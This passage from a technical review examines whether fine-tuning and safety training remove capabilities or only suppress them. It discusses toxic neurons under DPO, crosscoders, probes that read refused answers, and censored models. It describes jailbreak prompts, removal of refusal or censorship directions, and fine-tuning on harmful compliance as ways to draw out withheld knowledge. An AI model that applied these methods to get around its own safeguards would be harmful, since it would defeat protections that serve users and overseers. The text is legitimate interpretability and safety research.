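The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones where training helps most. The results above seem to show that fine-tuning mostly affects the last few layers, but when Zhao and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to part of the network, the final layers were a poor choice. Training one of the inner fifths of the 7-billion-parameter model brought it to 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while spreading a similar number of trainable parameters over every layer gave 28%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

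Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, replacing the first fifth of the base model's layers with their fine-tuned versions lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.001. Swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the middle layers absorb new information while the final layers overwrite old features. The swaps do show that the two models are similar enough for their layers to be interchangeable on an exam of this kind, which is evidence that supervised fine-tuning left most of the tested knowledge unchanged.

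### Copying activations between models

Weight differences are hard to connect to any particular ability. Activation patching is more direct. An experimenter saves a component's activation while a model runs on one input, then substitutes it for the same component's activation while the model runs on another input. If the output changes as predicted, the component carries the relevant information. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) extended this to pairs of models with cross-model activation patching. They gave a base model and a fine-tuned model the same input and copied activations from one to the other.

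The study examined a model's ability to keep track of which object is in which box. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on for seven boxes, then has to complete "Box F contains the". The base model was Meta's original Llama 7B. The three fine-tuned versions had trained on user conversations or arithmetic, not on boxes, but two of them did much better than the base model.

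To find the components responsible, Prakash and colleagues replaced the signal passing between pairs of attention heads in the base model with the signal from a scrambled problem. They kept the heads where this weakened the correct answer most, then pruned these to a circuit of 72. They tested the same 72 heads in every model by replacing the output of all the others with an average, so that the others could no longer contribute anything specific to the problem.

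| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | nothing (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The base model's circuit recovers 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, which is the main evidence that they reuse the old mechanism. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. However, the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points of accuracy that arithmetic training added.

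When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models directly, they found 175 heads in each, roughly a superset of the 72 in the base model's circuit. At least 103 of the 175 heads (59%) were therefore not in the base circuit. Those heads all existed in the base model, though, so fine-tuning added existing heads to the circuit rather than creating new ones. The percentage also depends on how many heads the researchers chose to include, because their method ranks heads by importance but doesn't set a cutoff.

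The added heads had the same functions as the old ones. In all four models, some heads detect the position in the text where the right object appears, others pass that position along, and a last group uses it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying activations from a second problem with different boxes and objects. When they copied the activations of the position heads, the model named the object in the original problem at the position of the second problem's answer.

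In cross-model patching, copying the output of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama 7B raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model. This works only if the two models still encode the information in compatible ways, which the training did not require.

The fetching heads' output contains the answer, so copying it also transfers the benefit of anything that improved earlier in the network. The result therefore doesn't show that training improved those heads in particular. Copying the output of the heads that pass the position along also helped substantially, which suggests that part of the improvement happened earlier. A successful patch identifies a place where the useful information is present, which may be later in the network than the change that produced it.

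The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models, and the ability it tracks improved. It is good evidence that fine-tuning can build on existing mechanisms, but weaker evidence about what happens to a behavior that training was meant to stop.

### The dispute over toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, to stop producing toxic language. Their account became a standard example of a bypassed capability, but part of it has since needed correcting.

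The account depends on how an MLP layer works. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the hidden state x, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the hidden state in proportion to that response:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here σ is the activation function. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognized toxic comments from the hidden states with 94% accuracy, then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. When these "toxic neurons" activate, they make the model more likely to produce insults and profanity. Subtracting one such neuron's value vector from the last hidden state cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

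DPO training lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters, including the toxic neurons' own, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 would mean the same direction). The toxic neurons responded less strongly to prompts that used to activate them, because the hidden state had shifted slightly, out of the region that triggers them.

Lee and colleagues traced the shift to many tiny changes in earlier layers. GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero, so they still add a little to the hidden state. As a hypothetical example, suppose an inactive neuron has activation −0.1 and training moves its value vector by −0.01 along some direction. Its contribution along that direction changes by +0.001, so 10,000 such neurons together add 10.

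On this account, the trained model still has the neurons that promote toxic text but avoids activating them. Lee and colleagues tested this by making a few of those neurons easier to activate, and the model's toxicity returned to about its original level.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) accept that the weights barely move but dispute that quieting the toxic neurons is what makes the model less toxic. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, is a co-author. The team trained four models with DPO, then used patching to measure how much the toxic neurons matter. In the pre-DPO version of each model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activation after DPO and left everything else alone. If the first account is complete, this should remove most of the toxicity.

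| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Before DPO, 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect explained | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Before DPO, four broad groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

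Fixing the toxic neurons at their average activations removed between 2.5% and 24% of the toxicity that DPO removed, with the highest share in the model that Lee and colleagues had studied. The averaging is unlikely to explain the shortfall. A neuron fixed at its average can't activate more strongly on the prompts that would normally trigger it most, so the patch probably suppresses the toxic neurons at least as thoroughly as DPO did.

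Yang and colleagues find the rest of the effect in small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, pushed less toward toxicity than before, while the others pushed more. The neurons that pushed less fall into four groups, based on whether they write toward or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced or nearly reproduced the effect of DPO.

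This last result is less impressive than it sounds. The four groups contain more than half of all the neurons, and Yang and colleagues selected them because their changes pointed away from toxicity. Combining all the helpful changes and none of the harmful ones would be expected to lower the toxicity score, and in two models the patch lowers it further than DPO does for this reason. Their attempt to imitate DPO without training provides better evidence. They shifted activations by 1% in 55% of the neurons, choosing each shift from the direction of the value vector alone, and matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, though the text quality measure fell somewhat. Small, widespread shifts are therefore enough to produce the effect. This doesn't establish that DPO works the same way, but together with the patching result it makes the distributed account the more likely one.

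Both accounts attribute the change to small contributions from many neurons, but they disagree about how those contributions lower toxicity. Lee and colleagues argue that they keep the toxic neurons from activating, while Yang and colleagues argue that most of them lower toxicity without going through the toxic neurons. In GPT-2, patching the neurons that write toward toxicity and had positive activations explains 41% of DPO's effect. This group includes the original toxic neurons. Also patching the neurons that write away from toxicity and had negative activations brings the total to 98%.

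A reverse patch could separate the two accounts. It would restore the trained model's toxic neurons to their old activations and change nothing else. Most of the toxicity should return if the first account is right, but if the second is right, no more than about a quarter should return in GPT-2 and almost none in Gemma or Llama. The reactivation test by Lee and colleagues amplified the neurons' responses rather than restoring them. It shows that toxic neurons can make the model toxic again when amplified enough, which is true on either account. The forward and reverse patches could also give different results, since the contributions of different neurons need not add up. In that case, no single percentage would describe how much the toxic neurons explain.

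Yang and colleagues used one probe per model to define a toxic direction, but insults, slurs and sexual content may lie along different directions. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, most neurons wrote toward toxicity along one and away from it along another, which made the four groups hard to define. This weakens the account of the four groups more than it weakens the evidence against the toxic-neuron account.

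The dispute also affects whether "wrapper" is the right term, since the word implies a localized change. If Yang and colleagues are right, DPO can suppress a behavior through small changes spread across the network, and an investigator who searches for a few responsible neurons could find none even though the capability is intact. They suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could make this suppression fail. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

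Lee and colleagues had already noticed that their result looked different from the late-layer wrappers in the counting experiments. They guessed that the drift penalty in preference training caused the difference, because it discourages large changes to any one weight. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. The late-layer changes that Zhao and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning fit this guess, but the models, data and measurements all differ between the studies. Training the same model on the same data with and without the penalty would be a much better test.

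### Looking for features that only the chat model has

Neurons are awkward units for any of these comparisons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better units. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents, and describes each hidden state as a sum of the few that are active. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. Each feature j has a single activation fⱼ on a given input but two directions, one for each model:

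base hidden state ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base), chat hidden state ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

A crosscoder learns one set of features for the base and chat models, and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. It reconstructs each model's activations as a weighted sum of that model's directions plus a constant. If a feature's base direction shrinks to zero while its chat direction stays large, the feature looks like something that only the chat model has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original version of the method gets the number of such features badly wrong, so its count is not a reliable measure of how much fine-tuning added.

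They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and it labeled 3,176 features as chat-only. Most of them turned out not to be specific to the chat model. The fault lies in the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse, which charges every active feature for the combined length of its two directions:

penalty = Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

When a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, setting its base direction to zero can reduce the sparsity penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept then disappears from the base model's half of the dictionary even though the base model still has it.

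The penalty also does not discourage duplicates. If a concept has activation 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, one shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. Splitting it into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature adds 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind that pointed in exactly the same direction.

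To find features wrongly labeled chat-only, they measured how well each one could help reconstruct the base model's hidden states. For each feature, they computed the best-fitting scale β in each model and took the ratio β(base)/β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They then replaced the penalty with a rule that allows only a fixed number of features to be active on average, so that a duplicate uses up a place another feature could have had. With this version, known as BatchTopK, most of the features labeled chat-only passed the test. They saw similar differences between the two versions in Llama 3 models and in models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning and medicine. Estimates of the number of new features from the older kind of crosscoder are therefore likely to be too high unless checked this way.

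The features that pass are recognizably related to the assistant role. Some respond when the user states something false or asks about the model's own feelings, and several respond to different grounds for refusal, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the chat model's predictions. They ran the upper half of the chat model on hidden states from the base model, which gave predictions that differed from the real chat model's, most of all in the first few tokens of a reply. They then added features from the 3,176 that the BatchTopK crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific. The top half closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens, while the bottom half closed only 6%. Using the whole dictionary closed 78%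 of the gap over those tokens but only 59% over complete replies, where the part of the chat model's hidden state that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A crosscoder can therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed, so a short list of new features doesn't mean that little else is different.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether chat training created the features. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an older one that has started to respond to different inputs. For example, the feature for false statements by the user could be new, or the base model may already have used it elsewhere.

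## Reading refused knowledge from hidden states

Comparing two models shows what fine-tuning changed, but a judge often wants to know only whether a model still represents a particular answer it declines to give. Linear probes can test this.

### Predicting an answer the model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The tests covered 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented names. For each group, they used about a dozen numerical attributes, such as a country's homicide rate, the divorce rate in an occupation or the share of a politician's statements that are lies.

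The harmless sentence was "This document describes" followed by the entity's name. The probes were trained to predict the number the model gave in response to one of two jailbreak prompts, neither of which contained the answer. Each layer had its own probe, which was tested on entities left out of the training.

The score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and answers, where 1 means they lie on a straight line and 0 means no linear relation. In Gemma 2 9B, it was around 0.7 for most occupation attributes and above 0.9 for some. At a correlation of 0.7, the predictions account for about half of the variation in the answers (0.7² = 0.49), and at 0.9, about four fifths. The two smaller models did much worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Probes worked best on countries and worst on politicians and invented names.

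These scores are probably a little too high, because Shrivastava and Holtzman report the score from the best layer for each attribute, and the highest of a few dozen noisy scores is partly due to luck. Some of the questions were also rarely refused. Gemma 2 9B refused every question about dishonesty in an occupation and 80% of those about IQ, but only 10% of those about the share of women and none about yearly income. A good probe for income therefore shows that the method works, but it isn't evidence about refused knowledge.

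### Probes carried over from the base model

Base models answer these questions without a jailbreak, so Shrivastava and Holtzman could train probes on the base models' hidden states and answers. They applied each probe unchanged to the tuned model's hidden states and compared its predictions with the tuned model's jailbroken answers. On many attributes of countries and occupations, the base-model probe did about as well as one trained on the tuned model. It often failed on politicians and invented names, where probes trained on the tuned model were frequently poor too.

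This part of the study bears most directly on the thin-wrapper idea, since it suggests that tuning left the relevant representation roughly where it was. But Shrivastava and Holtzman used the tuned model's answers as the test set, which appears to mean that they trained and tested the base model's probes on the same countries. If so, a probe that had memorized the base model's number for France would pass as long as tuning had not much changed either that number or the hidden state for France. That would still be evidence that tuning preserved something, but not that both models represent the attribute along a common direction. Testing the probes on countries left out of their training data would separate the two explanations.

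The failure on invented names is mildly reassuring. An invented person has no actual net worth, so if a probe predicted those answers as well as answers about countries, that would suggest probes can predict any number a model makes up. But the names are an imperfect control, because a name can suggest a sex or a nationality, which a model may associate with height or income. The failure on politicians is harder to interpret. The models presumably contain some information about many heads of government, but few texts record how fast they can run a mile.

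### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

To find out whether the refused numbers affect anything else the model does, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the tuned models to compare entities, for example to pick which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of entity and again needed a jailbreak to get answers. (It failed for invented names, which they left out.) A Bradley-Terry model turned the choices into a score s for each entity:

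P(i chosen over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

If one occupation has a score of 2 and another has 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being chosen. Shrivastava and Holtzman then used the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, to check whether the scores put the entities in the same order as the probe's predictions. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for both the IQ and the share of women in each occupation. Correlations for countries were higher on average.

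The model gives a similar ordering when asked in a different way, so the numbers are not an accident of one question format. Shrivastava and Holtzman also conclude that the model actively uses the information their probes decode, but a correlation can't establish that. The comparisons could depend on something else that correlates with the probe's predictions, such as an occupation's prestige. The study doesn't test for causation by shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the comparisons change. Both sets of answers also came from jailbroken models, and Gemma 2 9B refused questions about the share of women, one of the study's two leading examples, only 10% of the time.

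### What the labels leave open

The probes learned to predict the model's own answers rather than facts. This is a sensible way to judge whether training hid something, since the question is whether the model still contains the answer it would otherwise have given.

A probe could also succeed without finding a stored answer. Rich countries differ from poor ones in life expectancy, infant mortality, corruption and, in many texts, reported IQ, so a probe that detected only a country's level of development would predict all of these reasonably well. The model could then work out the refused number from facts it discusses freely, and no training short of removing those facts could prevent this. One check would be to test whether the probe predicts the refused answers better than a country's income alone does.

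Another possibility is that the models make up their answers when jailbroken. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained a second set of probes on hidden states from the jailbreak prompts themselves. For one of the two prompts, this raised the correlation by more than 0.1 for nearly every attribute. For the other, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. They acknowledge that the improvement may mean the models were making up answers in response to the prompt, but they later call it surprisingly small and take it as a sign that jailbreaks uncover stored "beliefs".

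The improvement is weak evidence for either reading. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model is about to produce the number, so its hidden state has to contain the answer whether the model retrieved it or invented it. The correlation from the harmless sentence is more informative. When it is high, the answer follows from something the model associates with the entity before anyone asks the question. The gain was 0.9 for Gemma 2 2B's answers about the average weight of people in an occupation, so the correlation from the harmless sentence can have been at most 0.1, and the model quite likely invented those answers.

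The largest gap is between these attributes and the knowledge that safety training is mainly meant to withhold. A linear probe outputs a single number, such as an estimate of a country's IQ, whereas instructions for making a weapon are a long sequence of steps that depend on one another. The correlations that Shrivastava and Holtzman report therefore can't be extended to dangerous know-how, and they list the restriction to numerical attributes among their limitations.

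### Controls for a probing result

High accuracy on a probe's own training data means very little. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave language models 24 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China and 24 matched questions on other topics, then trained linear classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers were 100% accurate on their training data at every layer tested in all nine models. Classifiers trained to tell food from technology were also 100% accurate. In Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, from an early layer on, so were classifiers trained on shuffled labels. With 48 points in 4,096 dimensions, some plane will separate them however they are labeled.

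On questions they hadn't seen, classifiers trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, which is chance, while those trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100%. In a stricter test, Frank trained classifiers on five topics and tested them on a sixth, such as Tibet. Accuracy on the left-out topic averaged 94% to 100% at each model's best layer, so the models represent political sensitivity in a way that generalizes across topics.

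Shrivastava and Holtzman tested their ordinary probes on unseen entities, so simple overfitting can't explain their results. It would still be useful to shuffle the answers randomly among the occupations and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer, to see how high a correlation chance can produce.

A second control is to test the probe on a model that never learned the facts, or on questions the model could never answer. If the probe does equally well there, its answers must come from something other than the model's knowledge. Dingeto used such questions as a baseline.

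The third control is a classifier that uses only the words of the input. Occupation titles contain words such as "manager" and "assistant", which are enough to make a fair guess at income without any language model. A probe has to outperform this classifier before its success counts as evidence of knowledge in the model. None of these controls protects against the opposite error, in which a probe fails to find knowledge that retraining shows was already in the weights.

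### Recognizing harm and knowing the answer

Many probing studies of safety training test whether a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but their results don't show whether it could fulfill the harmful ones. For example, a model may be able to classify a request for a nerve agent recipe as dangerous without being able to provide the recipe.

Researchers had often treated the direction that produces refusals as the model's representation of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pulled the two apart in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. (This is a different team from the one that swapped layers between models.) They measured hidden states at two places: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the formatting markers that separate the request from the reply. At the first, they scored each request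 by

Δ = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

where h is the hidden state, cos is the cosine similarity and the two μ's are the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests. A positive Δ means that the request looks harmful to the model. At the second place, they computed the same kind of score from the averages for refused and accepted requests.

The informative cases are the ones where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the hidden states for these cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last marker they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse it.

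Clusters are only correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction carried the model's judgment of harm, both pushes should have produced "Certainly". This is stronger evidence than Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes provide for their numbers, because Zhao and colleagues changed the representation and found that the judgment changed too.

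Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. The refusal representation was similarly stable, even though the models no longer refused these requests. An investigator who had only the probe's output would therefore have missed the large change in behavior.

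### A probe that survives a rotation

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the independent researcher Tsatsos (October 2026) asked how long a harmfulness probe stays useful as developers keep training a model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model.

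The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. For example, a safe request might ask how to kill a Python process, and an unsafe one how to kill a person. A second set, not used for training, included harmless requests that sound harmful and requests that are actually toxic, both from the OR-Bench benchmark. Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUROC, as well as the angle between the directions that separate safe from unsafe requests in the base model and in its successor.

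| Base model | AUROC on base | Reasoning successor: angle, change in AUROC | Chat successor: angle, change in AUROC | Harmful-sounding but harmless requests flagged on base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 | 29% |

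A rotation of 35 degrees sounds as if it should ruin a fixed probe, but the arithmetic explains why it doesn't. Let d be the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe requests, in units of their spread. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For two round clouds of points, a rotation by θ leaves the old probe with a share cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Reducing that to 1.57 gives an AUROC of 0.87, so rotation alone would cost only about three points.

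The probes did even better than this rule predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation on the reasoning models. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, and part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect its output. The rotation also wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they rotated by comparable amounts. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning has changed an ability or a concept.

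It is less clear what the probes detected. On XSTest they beat the best word-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On the OR-Bench prompts the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama it was within the uncertainty. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that merely sound harmful. On the reasoning models, the share of these harmless requests flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. AUROC does not reflect this kind of shift because it depends only on how requests rank against each other, not on the cutoff.

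So the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. Tsatsos points to an earlier, harsher result by Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that simple word counts detected malicious requests as well as probes did. The base models could already separate many unsafe requests from safe ones, which suggests that this recognition comes from pretraining and that later training uses it.

### Censored models and facts that can be checked

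Some open-weight models from Chinese developers refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or answer them falsely. These questions test hidden knowledge better than questions about disputed IQ figures, because the suppressed facts are on record. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compiles 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain. The facts came from an uncensored model, and a second one verified them.

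Over ten answers to each question, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model mentioned 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty that didn't cover the censored topics, it mentioned 73%. The training couldn't have taught the model what happened at Tiananmen, so the facts must already have been in its weights. However, Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which selects for knowledge that survived. The result therefore shows that censorship can leave facts intact, but not how often it does.

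They also trained a probe to detect false answers, using pairs in which the model makes the same statement about an unrelated subject, once when instructed to be accurate and once when instructed to give false information. Because the statement is identical in both cases, the probe can't rely on its wording. On the censored answers, the probe did nearly as well on the 8-billion-parameter model as asking that model to judge the answers itself, but it did worse on a 32-billion-parameter one.

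In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reused the 90 questions with probes trained on a much larger collection of about 163,000 conversations in which the context reveals any falsehood. On all but the smallest of six censored models, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect. However, the researchers kept only answers that a judge model had rated almost certainly false or almost certainly true. Official propaganda and plain history also use different vocabularies, so a classifier that sees only the words might do well on these answers too.

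Both teams' probes classify an answer the model has already given, which is easier than predicting the missing answer, as Shrivastava and Holtzman's earlier probes did. A model might represent a claim about Tiananmen as false without being able to give the true account. The facts that emerged after honesty training are therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than the probes are.

There is also some evidence that the censorship comes from post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text. The activations also matched on other subjects but diverged sharply on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such gap. However, the comparison can't show whether the developer installed the behavior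 on purpose or whether the activations differ because knowledge is missing.

Frank found that detecting a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to censorship. Probes detected political content in Yi 1.5 9B as they did in the other models, yet Yi refused none of the political questions in English and few in Chinese. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with data quality. Counting refusals can also miss censorship. Qwen3 8B refused a quarter of the sensitive questions in Chinese, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none but gave answers that got the highest possible score for following the official line.

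Frank then removed the direction associated with political sensitivity from four models' hidden states and reports that three of them answered accurately as a result. In the hand-coded results, however, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 of a panel of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. In the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, the intervention ended the refusals but produced almost no correct answers. The model named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, in 39% of its replies and gave the wrong date in another 20%.

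Frank's explanation is that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with the direction that triggers censorship. If so, the intervention caused the wrong answers, and they don't show that training erased the facts. Casademunt and colleagues' honesty training supports this explanation, since it drew most of the facts out of a closely related Qwen3 model of the same size. An investigator who tried only the first method on Qwen3 8B could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

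## Recovering lost skills by changing the prompt

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at skills nobody meant to suppress, such as translating or answering trivia questions. These side effects are convenient to study because the right answers are harmless and easy to check. The simplest way to test whether a skill is still there is to change the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. If the new prompt restores the skill without supplying the answer, the fine-tuning did not remove it.

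In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and reply "True" or "False". After 300 updates, 90% of its replies to trivia questions were also "True" or "False", even though each prompt included an example question and answer. After 500 updates, it also gave one of these two replies more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

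The model learned the format of the replies before it learned the task. Wang and colleagues showed this by shuffling the labels, so that the data still taught the model to reply "True" or "False" but not when to give each answer. At the start of training, the shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction as the real data (a cosine similarity near 1). By update 400, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

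We therefore can't tell from a reply of "True" to a trivia question whether the model still has the answer. Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by first training a removable set of input vectors to learn the format, then training the model. This supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't show what the damaged model had kept, because the method produces a different model.

### A mixture of tasks

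In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argue that a model implicitly infers which task it faces, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference toward the fine-tuning data. Abilities from pretraining then go unused, but a different prompt can recover them.

The idea of implicit inference goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021), which sought to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A pretraining document usually keeps to one topic or style, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of document it is reading. In the same way, it can infer what the examples in a prompt have in common. Xie and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified setting and reproduced the effect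 in small networks.

The account can be written as a weighted mixture over tasks θ:

P(y | x) = Σ P(θ | x) · P(y | x, θ)

P(θ | x) is the probability the model assigns to each task θ given the prompt x, and P(y | x, θ) is the probability that it answers y if it is doing task θ. On the implicit-inference account, fine-tuning mainly changes P(θ | x).

This invented example has a trivia question and two possible tasks: answering trivia and replying "True" or "False". The second task never gives the right answer, so the chance of a correct reply is the product of the two middle columns.

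| | Probability of the trivia task | Accuracy on that task | Chance of a correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| After, skill hidden | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Skill hidden, better prompt | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| After, skill lost | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Skill lost, better prompt | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the second and third rows, only the task probabilities have changed. An ordinary test gives 0.04 whether the skill is hidden or lost, but testing with the better prompt shows which it is.

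The formula explains little by itself, because almost any change in behavior can be described as a change in task probabilities. Testing it requires a separate way to measure which task the model is doing. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used function vectors for this. They gave a model examples of a task, found the ten attention heads that contributed most to correct answers, and added up those heads' average outputs to get a vector that represents the task inside the model.

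They then fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of new tasks and tested them on other tasks, including HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion. Two interventions improved performance without changing the weights. Adding the original model's HellaSwag vector to a fine-tuned model's hidden states raised its HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector for the newest training task also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1.

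Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones rather than overwrite them. Their interventions support this for the part of the loss that they reversed, though they report the added vector's best result from five layers, which makes its effect look somewhat stronger. They also found that after training on a series of classification tasks, the chat version of Llama 2 7B fell from 58 to 47 on HellaSwag without examples in the prompt, but from 59 to 24 with five examples. The examples should have made the task easier to identify. Jiang and colleagues think that fine-tuning had distorted how the model infers a task from examples. If so, fine-tuning can disable the prompts an investigator would use to look for a hidden skill.

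### Spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues, who ran the experiment on 100,000 invented people, gave the name "spurious forgetting" to a drop in performance that doesn't come from a loss of knowledge. They summarize the distinction in a formula:

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

Task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. The plus sign is misleading because a model with perfect knowledge and no alignment would score close to zero, which a product, as in the mixture, describes better. The evidence also differs in kind, since Zheng and colleagues recovered the facts by retraining the model on facts about other people. This shows that the answers were still in the weights, but not that a prompt could have retrieved them.

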